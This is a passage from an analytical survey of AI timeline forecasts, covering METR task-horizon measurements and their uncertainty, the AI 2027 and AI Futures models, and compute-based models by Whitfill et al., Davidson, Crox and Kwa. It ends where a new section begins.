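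An update by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 introduced METR's next suite, TH2. It gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, almost the same as the original suite gave for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the first suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, including tests of research judgement, on which the models did much worse. The doubling time does not show the predicted slowdown, although a line fitted through several years of models would be slow to show one.

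The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found can't fully explain the faster trend. Horizons passed through it between GPT-4 and the start of 2025, so some of the growth in those years was probably easier than it looks. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the measured horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, entirely above the flat stretch. That is a doubling roughly every three months, though the twelve-hour figure is the weak point in this calculation.

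### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

The horizons and intervals for the first five models below come from Time Horizon 1.1. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models may differ a little.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ horizon |
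|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. The suite had plenty of both for GPT-4, but few that Opus 4.6 mostly failed. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks that take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

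METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples its tasks and runs thousands of times, so some tasks are repeated and others left out, and fits the curve again each time. If a sample leaves out several of the few tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, it contains little evidence of the model's limits on long tasks, and the horizon rises sharply. The many shorter tasks that the model passes limit how low the horizon can go. The interval's upper bound is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower bound is the estimate divided by about 2.3.

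Adding hard tasks narrows the intervals around horizon estimates. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its horizon on the original suite, and the additional long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced that to 2.3 times. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26, and its intervals don't include uncertainty about task length. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

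In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published time horizons and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. Published horizons can also lag behind those of the strongest systems, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR doesn't evaluate every model.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon because the errors are shared across models. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. This is less true of the newest models, whose horizons depend on a handful of long tasks that older models could not do at all. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped. The two horizons had previously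 grown at the same rate, so part of the jump may be noise. When models can do almost all the tasks in a suite, the 80% horizon is the better guide because more tasks are close to it in length than to the 50% horizon.

### From a trend to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose a threshold horizon and count the doublings needed to reach it. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours. Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who were given a month for any task could also write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful. Using the trend since 2019, their central estimate was that AI would be able to finish month-long software tasks in mid-2029.

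The forecast date is earlier if the extrapolation starts from Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of 12 hours. The threshold is 14 times longer, or 3.8 doublings. At the November doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks 14 months after February 2026, in spring 2027. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, they would take 27 months, until spring 2028. Even the slower rate gives a date about a year before the paper's estimate, because recent models have exceeded the old trend.

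The uncertainty in the starting point matters just as much. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the fast trend reaches the threshold in August 2027 and the slow one around the start of 2029. If it was 66 hours, the fast trend had reached the threshold by the summer of 2026. Requiring 80% reliability on month-long tasks adds a little over two doublings, or about eight more months on the fast trend and 16 on the slow one.

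Cotra's forecast for 2026 started from the same arithmetic. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and at a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

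A forecast of when AI will finish month-long software tasks needs a further step to give a date for automated AI research. A commenter on *interpreting the metr time horizons post* added such a step. Using a doubling time of three and a half months, the commenter extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 23.8 months, then allowed two more years to reach artificial general intelligence, which gave a date of 2029. The two additional years were a guess, and they make up about half of the forecast period. Forecasters can avoid the extra step by choosing a longer task length to represent the milestone itself, but then they have to guess that length.

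### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The AI Futures Project extrapolated task length in April 2025, when it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic led the timelines forecast behind it. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding work that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The group later adopted a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, which puts less weight on speed and cost.

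One of their two methods extrapolated the horizon. It started from the best 80% horizon at the time, 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the doublings needed to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Nobody knew what that horizon was, so each forecaster gave a range for it and another for the doubling time. A program then drew values from these ranges thousands of times and calculated a date from each draw, which produced a spread of dates.

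Lifland and Jurkovic corrected the simple recipe in several ways. In some of the simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially. They also let AI speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. As the simulated AI improved, each month produced more than a month's progress at the old rate, so the remaining doublings took less calendar time.

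The forecasters also added time for agents to become fast and cheap enough, because an agent that can finish the necessary tasks may still be too slow or too expensive to replace a company's engineers. They then subtracted some time because METR mostly measures public models, and a company will have a superhuman coder internally before it announces one.

Their other method relied less on METR's trend. They extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems, to the point where agents would match the best people. They then added the estimated time needed to close each gap between those problems and real engineering, such as working in a very large codebase or without quick feedback. The horizon was one of these gaps, so both methods used task length.

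In the first year, measured horizons grew more slowly than the steepest version of the forecast predicted. In August 2025, a reader in the discussion started by tdo noted that the faster-than-exponential line published with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The reader doubted that any model would close the gap in time, and none that METR measured appears to have done so. Claude Opus 4.5, which led at the end of 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over five hours, and at the usual ratio its 80% horizon would have been about one hour. This counts against that line, but much less against the forecast as a whole, which gave substantial weight to ordinary exponential growth and to later dates.

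The group has since applied the same method to quantities other than task length. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated AI's research taste, employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. These simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Extrapolating from the employees' reports gave the latest date, although the forecasters warned that such reports may exaggerate how much AI helps.

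## How computing growth and task length are linked in one model

A trend line fitted to METR's task horizons plots them against calendar time, but agents improve because developers train them with more computation and find better algorithms. The horizon's doubling time will hold only while those efforts keep growing as they have, so a forecaster who expects that growth to slow needs a model of how they affect the horizon.

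### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built such a model from two equations. The first makes the horizon depend on effective compute:

`Y = F(A × C)`

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is a smooth function of unknown shape.

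The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

`dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ`

The left side is the speed at which A rises over calendar time t, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the computation that researchers spend on experiments. Two positive constants, λ and β, set how much extra experiments help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the steepness of METR's fitted curve.)

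Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments stayed at the same scale, progress would slow as A rose. Steady progress needs E^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Write r(X) for the growth rate of X, meaning the yearly change in its logarithm, and that condition becomes:

`r(A) = (λ/β) × r(E)`

While compute grows as fast as it does now, algorithmic progress approaches this rate with a half-life of months, so Whitfill and colleagues assumed that it always proceeds at this rate.

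Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Effective compute grows at the rate r(C) + r(A), so the horizon grows at γ times that. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, C + E, then:

`r(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × r(C + E)`

Horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been constant. This makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ. If F keeps this form, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year, and a horizon doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

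The claim that compute drives the horizon comes from the model's equations, because the two trends alone can't establish it. Any two quantities that both grow steadily have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. The second equation is easier to dispute than the first because it leaves out researchers.

### A test on two model families

The power law makes a prediction that does not depend on calendar time. Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, all trained with the same algorithms. A is fixed within such a family, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in every family.

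Whitfill and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels.

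The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. The ratio of data to parameters has probably stayed closer to constant across the models in METR's trend. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (its error in predicting text). The single slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

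Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45. At that value, ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. The straight line fit reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, but two model families from 2024 are a small sample, and they did not consider the result decisive.

γ also yields an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, which at this γ requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. Records of training runs show how much of that came from physical compute, and the rest must have come from algorithms. The paper's estimate is 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval that runs from 1.9x to 37x. Kwa's growth rates for early 2026 multiply to nearly the same total, 13x, but with 5x from algorithms. The total is evidently easier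 to pin down than the split, and the split matters if one source of growth slows before the other.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

To turn the result into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the old trend continued. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would on the old trend.

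A slowdown in compute growth delays distant thresholds more than near ones because more of the remaining growth falls after the slowdown. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028, a horizon that was one year away on the old trend takes two years to reach, and one that was five years away takes ten.

Agents have since exceeded the trend used in the paper. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6 puts month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028, before most of the projected slowdown, so most of the delay to that milestone would disappear. The delay would remain for task lengths of years or decades, which some forecasters use as the threshold for the Automated Coder.

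The flattening seen in the Llama and Qwen data would make delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

They also checked what happens when human researchers count as an input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That correction is small, but it doesn't include AI labour. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute, because it assumes that only experiments limit progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. If that is even roughly right,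 labour already matters too much for horizon growth to be strictly proportional to compute growth.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulation, first released in December 2025, keeps the idea that the horizon depends on effective compute, but it has a fuller account of how algorithms improve. In Kwa's summary, posted in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the equation for software efficiency has the same form as the one above, with research effort in place of experiment compute:

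`dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × research taste × experiment throughput`

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the compute available for experiments. Each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, and both have diminishing returns. For example, the work done by coders in parallel grows with roughly the square root of their number, so four times as many coders do about twice as much.

The simulation starts with projections of the leading company's compute and human workforce. It then repeats a cycle:

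1. The current level of effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, along an S-shaped curve.
2. People move to the other tasks, which increases total coding labour.
3. More coding labour allows more experiments, and software efficiency rises faster.
4. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the new level of effective compute.

An Automated Coder (AC) arrives when effective compute reaches a set level, which the modellers estimate using METR's measurements. They first simulate past progress with human researchers alone to estimate effective compute at each AI model's release date. They then pair those estimates with the models' 80% horizons, which converts the horizon trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They extend this trend to the threshold horizon and use the effective compute at that point as the level required for an AC.

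The forecaster still has to choose the threshold horizon. At launch, Lifland set his at about 130 years of human work. METR's suite has no tasks that long, so the modellers imagine an extended version of the suite. Kwa objected in the comments that even a three-year horizon seemed far longer than AI would need before the bottleneck shifted from coding to experiments and research taste. Kokotajlo agreed that 130 years was too high and had chosen a lower figure.

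METR's horizon trend has a direct role only in the first part of the path to fully automated research, up to AC. After that, the time to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is at AC, how fast that taste improves with effective compute, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The modellers estimated that rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures.

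### The doubling-difficulty parameter

To extend the horizon trend, the modellers also have to decide whether each doubling takes as much effective compute as the last. The doubling-difficulty parameter is the factor by which that amount, counted in OOMs, changes from one doubling to the next. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes half an OOM, or about 3.2 times today's effective compute. The following two then depend on the parameter:

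| Parameter | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 OOMs | 0.45 OOMs | 0.405 OOMs | 1.355 OOMs |
| 1.0 | 0.50 OOMs | 0.50 OOMs | 0.50 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| 1.1 | 0.50 OOMs | 0.55 OOMs | 0.605 OOMs | 1.655 OOMs |

Three doublings of task length require 23 times today's effective compute if the parameter is 0.9, and 45 times if it is 1.1. The gap widens with every further doubling. Thomas Kwa of METR reported that changing the parameter could move the model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

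If the ratio between successive steps is below 1, infinitely many steps add up to a finite amount. With a first step of 0.5 OOMs and a ratio of 0.9, the total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 OOMs, at which point the horizon is infinite. The modellers regard this as a reason to prefer ratios below 1, because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite.

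The power law of Whitfill and colleagues corresponds to a parameter of exactly 1, and the flattening in their data suggests a value above 1. This conflicts with the modellers' argument about the shape of the curve, but the two concern different parts of it. The Llama and Qwen results describe models far weaker than today's agents, while the modellers' argument is about horizons far longer than anyone has measured. Both could be right if doublings get harder for a while and then easier, but a single constant parameter can't represent that.

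The parameter also determines how much the choice of threshold horizon matters. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year of about 2,000 hours is 11 doublings away, and 128 working years is 18. If the first doubling takes half an OOM, the longer threshold takes 3.5 more OOMs than the shorter one with a parameter of 1, but only 0.8 more with a parameter of 0.9. People who expect doublings to get easier can therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred and still forecast similar dates.

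### A compute requirement derived from agents

Linking task length to computing growth makes the horizon-based forecast a compute-threshold forecast too. Like Cotra and Davidson, the AI Futures Model estimates a compute requirement and forecasts when effective compute will reach it. Cotra based the requirement on the brain, while the AI Futures Project bases it on the measured performance of agents. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the horizon's only purpose in the model was to set this requirement, and that Cotra's biological anchors could have supplied it instead.

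Starting from agents is useful when effective compute is hard to measure. If task length must double 11 times at four months per doubling, and effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, each doubling takes 0.37 OOMs. The requirement is then 4 OOMs above today's level, and reaching it takes 44 months. If effective compute is really growing by 1.5 OOMs a year, each doubling takes 0.5 OOMs and the requirement is 5.5 OOMs away, but reaching it still takes 44 months. The error cancels because the same growth rate sets both the requirement and how fast compute approaches it. It would not cancel in Cotra's model, where the requirement is based on biology and does not depend on the growth rate.

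The cancellation also means that the compute simulation gives the same forecast as the plain trend while growth stays steady and the doubling-difficulty parameter is 1. The simulation changes the forecast when future growth differs from past growth, whether because companies can't buy chips as fast or because AI speeds up research.

The model links task length to computing growth correctly only if the modellers know how fast effective compute was growing during the measured trend. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that present progress was as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. It dropped this approximation because AI had begun to speed up progress noticeably. The approximation underestimated the growth of effective compute, so the model assigned too little compute to each doubling of task length. Combining that low requirement with the actual, faster growth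 gave dates for AC that were too early.

The horizon is no longer the only measurement that can set the requirement. In the same update, the AI Futures Project added two others:

- **Coding uplift.** The modellers choose the automation curve that matches present uplift and the rate at which it is rising, then find the level of effective compute at which AI can do every coding task.
- **Revenue.** They relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to capability, guess what revenue would be when AC arrives, and read off the capability level.

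All three modellers combine the methods but give uplift the most weight. They prefer it because the uplift threshold for AC is less uncertain than the horizon threshold, and because forecasts based on uplift depend less on whether growth is faster than exponential. The horizon's main advantage is that it is easier to measure.

Kwa's simpler model leaves out the task horizon but still calculates a compute requirement, using the share of AI research already automated and how steeply that share rises with effective compute. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges for the slope and for automation in January 2026 (37.5%), 99% automation needs about two million times that month's effective compute, or 6.3 orders of magnitude more. Both midpoints are educated guesses, so the requirement is based on current AI but on little measurement.

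### When training compute is no longer one number

All these versions express capability as a function of a single quantity, training compute multiplied by software efficiency. This assumption was easier to defend when developers used nearly all their training compute to predict text. They now also use a lot of it for reinforcement learning, and they can let a finished model compute for longer on each problem, which improves its results without further training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in capability.

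The mix of training compute matters for forecasts as well as for comparisons. If a company uses 95 units of compute for text prediction and raises its reinforcement learning compute from 5 units to 95, reinforcement learning compute grows 19-fold but total training compute less than doubles. A model that tracks only the total would count most of the resulting improvement as better algorithms and might project similar gains in the future. But another 19-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply total training compute by ten.

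The AI Futures Model partly accounts for the compute needed to run AI. To count as an Automated Coder, a system must do the coding with no more than 5% of the company's compute, so one that needs more than that to match human engineers does not qualify. This condition restricts the milestone but does not change how the model measures training.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its answer was to tie effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which supplies the measure of capability that any estimate of software efficiency needs. The conversion is a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute:

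`ECI = 161 + (15 / m) × log10(effective compute / effective compute in August 2026)`

Here 161 is the leading score in August, 15 is the points it gained each year, and m is the number of OOMs effective compute grows each year. If effective compute grows 13x a year, m is 1.11 and each OOM is worth 13.5 points. A requirement of three more OOMs then corresponds to a score of about 201.

The modellers can now compare the simulation with published benchmark results without knowing how a company divided its training compute. The scale can still change, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index in November 2026. Stretching or shifting all the scores uniformly would make no difference, because the two August figures would change with them, but changing the spacing between weak and strong models would alter the line.

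The ECI measures current AI capability better than it predicts future capability. In the simulation, growth in training compute and software efficiency still drives capability, and every order of magnitude still adds the same number of points. If the 15 points a year came partly from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat, the trend line is too steep for the years ahead, and the model will reach its required capability level too soon.

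## Whether the two methods give the same dates

The AI Futures Model uses task lengths to set a compute requirement, so its dates can't show whether the two methods agree. Forecasts that rely mainly on one method are a better test, and their published dates are more than twenty years apart. Cotra's brain-based model put transformative AI in 2050, while the models behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Most of the gap exists because Cotra wrote five years earlier, dated a harder milestone and assumed much slower progress.

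### The published dates

A forecaster often has two answers: the model's output, and an overall estimate that allows for what the model might have missed. Readers confuse the two, and also mistake the most likely year for the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote about 2027 in *AI 2027* because they thought it the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objects that several newspapers compared 2027 with the next model's median, which made the change in forecast look larger than it was.

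| Forecast | Method | Milestone | Model output | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute threshold | Transformative AI | 2050 (2040 to 2090) | Close to the model |
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute threshold | All cognitive tasks | About 2040 | – |
| GATE, 2025 | Compute threshold | All tasks | 2034 | – |
| Crox's re-run of Davidson, 2025 | Compute threshold | All economic tasks | Late 2028; scenarios average 2030 (2026 to 2035) | – |
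| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Time horizon | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two versions) | Lifland 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizon converted to compute | AC | Kokotajlo 2029; Lifland late 2030 | Kokotajlo 2030; Lifland mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) |
| Kwa, February 2026 | Compute, starting from the share of research already automated | 99% automation | Mid- to late 2032 (mostly early to mid-2030s) | – |
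| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | Time horizon converted to compute | AC | – | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, converted to compute | AC | Kokotajlo December 2027 | Kokotajlo November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030); Halstead January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050); Lifland January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
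| AI Futures Model, November 2026 | Only simulations that match AI's estimated speedup of research | SAR | February 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The ranges are not comparable because the AI Futures Model's run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, Cotra's compares aggressive with conservative settings, and Crox's covers three scenarios. The GATE date comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which quotes it for GATE's median inputs.

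In the same post, Lifland said his overall view was later than his model's output because he wanted to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't simulate. Kokotajlo added one year. When AI Futures Project revised the dates in April, it started from medians of late 2029 and early 2032, which had already moved slightly since December. The larger moves in April and November came after AI progressed faster than the forecasters had expected.

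### Davidson's model with newer inputs

In 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with data Davidson did not have. He changed the assumptions about how fast effective compute grows and how much of it full automation requires, and tried each change separately.

In the original model, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's data showed the physical computation in leading training runs growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, so Crox used about 12x. To reproduce this in the model, Crox made the share of chips used for training grow by 150% a year instead of 55%, and the inputs to software research grow 2.4x a year. In Davidson's model, each doubling of those inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so 2.4x growth in inputs makes algorithms about three times as efficient (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). This change alone moved the forecast date of full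 automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox based the new compute requirement on what AI could already do. Crox judged, partly from RE-Bench results, where agents scored about as well as people given four hours, that systems from late 2024 such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central guess of 2.5%. Crox estimated that the best of these systems had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had put the compute gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude, so a system already past 1% needed a little over five more. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32. With the old growth rate, the lower requirement alone moved the forecast for full automation to 2032.

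Both changes together gave late 2028. The date formula offers a rough check, starting every case from 10^27 effective FLOP at the end of 2024:

| Requirement | Growth per year | Date from the formula | Date from Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2.5x | 2047 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 12x | Spring 2033 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 2.5x | Spring 2038 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 12x | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |

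The formula assumes steady growth, and Davidson's model does not. At the old growth rate, the model's date for full automation is six or seven years earlier than the formula's, because in the model AI speeds up research and investors spend more. The model gives a later date only with the old requirement and fast growth, probably because it caps training at 10% of the world's computing supply and fast growth reaches that cap early.

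Each of the two changes alone makes the forecast date five to eight years earlier, but both together make it less than 12 years earlier, because cutting the compute requirement by an order of magnitude saves less time when compute grows faster.

Crox nevertheless summarised the result as "around 2030". That figure is the average of three scenarios that Crox worked out in a spreadsheet, outside the model:

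- **Aggressive (2026).** AI could already do 10% of research tasks, the gap between 1% and 100% was 4.5 orders of magnitude, and growth did not slow.
- **Central (2027 or 2028).** AI could do 2.5% of research tasks, the gap was six orders of magnitude, and growth slowed modestly.
- **Conservative (2035).** AI could do only 1% of research tasks and the gap was eight orders of magnitude. Algorithms improved 1.5x a year, and the growth of physical compute slowed to the same rate by the early 2030s.

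The average is 2029.7 if the central scenario is set at 2028. The slow scenario raises the average, so Crox's central expectation was earlier than the headline date. The aggressive scenario has already failed, since 2026 is almost over and AI is still far from doing all economic tasks.

The guess about how much AI could already do has little effect on the date. If Crox had used 1% instead of 2.5%, the requirement would have been 5 × 10^32, which would take about four months longer to reach at 12x growth a year. The width of the gap matters more, since widening it from 4.5 to eight orders of magnitude adds more than three years at the same growth rate.

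*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone moved the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034. The rest of the change required a judgement, informed by tests of agents, about how much research AI could already do.

### Why the growth estimate was too low

The growth figures in these two accounts look inconsistent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares an expected 3.6x a year with an actual 10.7x, while Crox compares 2.5x with 12x. Splitting each total into physical compute and algorithms explains most of the difference:

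| Growth per year | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, in Crox's account | 2.0x | 1.24x | 2.5x |
| Expected, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x |
| Actual, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x |
| Actual, in Crox's account | 4x | 3x | 12x |

The expected figures for physical compute equal the total divided by the algorithmic part. By coincidence, 3.6 is both the figure Cotra and Davidson expected for effective compute and the figure Epoch AI measured for physical compute.

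The accounts agree about algorithms but differ over physical compute. Crox used a slightly higher estimate of the actual growth in physical compute. The expected growth may differ because spending in Davidson's model speeds up when investors realise what AI could earn. The share of chips used for training grows 55% a year before that point and 110% a year afterwards. Crox's figure of 2.5x describes the earlier phase, while 3.6x would fit the later one.

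The estimate of algorithmic progress was the largest source of error in both accounts. Measured in orders of magnitude, it explains about three quarters of the shortfall in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and a little over half in Crox's figures. Crox describes the new growth as about five times faster, which compares growth of 12 times a year with 2.5 times a year. For dates, it is better to compare the rates in orders of magnitude, which are 1.08 and 0.40 a year, making the new growth 2.7 times as fast.

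The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on measured how much computation successive networks needed in training to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, an improvement of 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this rate to between 1.2x and 1.4x, but even the original figure was far below 3x. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, and the choice of data accounts for the rest.

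*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that AlexNet's performance was too easy a target. Researchers had already found most of the possible reductions in compute for that target, while large reductions remained for tasks at the limit of AI's ability. Measured rates of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had expected slower progress on hard tasks, though she warned that some readers would want to adjust the figure the other way.

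Correcting Cotra's weak estimate of algorithmic progress could have moved her forecast about 15 years earlier. On her assumptions, a company in 2035 would spend about $20 billion on its largest training run, and each dollar would buy 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020, they would multiply that total by 14 million, giving 2 × 10^36 FLOP in 2020 terms. With Cotra's own rates, the largest training run would not reach that level until about 2050. This calculation assumes that algorithms could keep improving at 3x a year for 15 years.

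Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had earlier criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute as fixed values instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. A range that included 3x might have shown how much the date depended on the guess. The replacement is also uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points and could not separate better algorithms from better training data, and Kwa's estimate for early 2026 was 5x.

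### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR tests how much of its result survives in a model with eight. One equation describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

`dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)`

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so they spread their labour over the remaining 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

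The other equation says how much of the research AI can do at each level of effective compute, C × S:

`f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))`

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, v sets how quickly the share rises, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to agents' success rates. Together the equations form a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's model.

This feedback is fairly weak. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21. Raising automation from 37.5% to 99% multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by 62, but research output rises only 2.4x. With β at 0.65, research output must also rise 4.5x for every tenfold gain in software efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Much of the progress therefore comes from growth in compute and staff. Kwa assumes that staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

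Kwa led METR's original paper on the time horizon but left the measure out of the simpler model because it seemed too poorly defined to determine whether each doubling is easier than the last. The model instead uses a direct estimate of how fast software is improving.

The note gives the median date for 99% automation as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. At the midpoints, 99% automation was 6.3 orders of magnitude away in January 2026. Steady growth of 13x a year would cover that by autumn 2031. The simulated median is about a year later because compute growth slows after 2029 and AI's help does not fully make up for software improvements getting harder.

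The date depends mostly on two parameters, v and β. Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and the median date stays before 2036 unless that multiple is above 37. Setting β as high as 0.9 still gives a date of 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute hardly affects the date, since both are growing fast.

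Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This seems too strong, because the distributions Kwa used assign zero probability to values outside the guessed ranges. Kwa also thought that testing against past data was probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### How much disagreement remains

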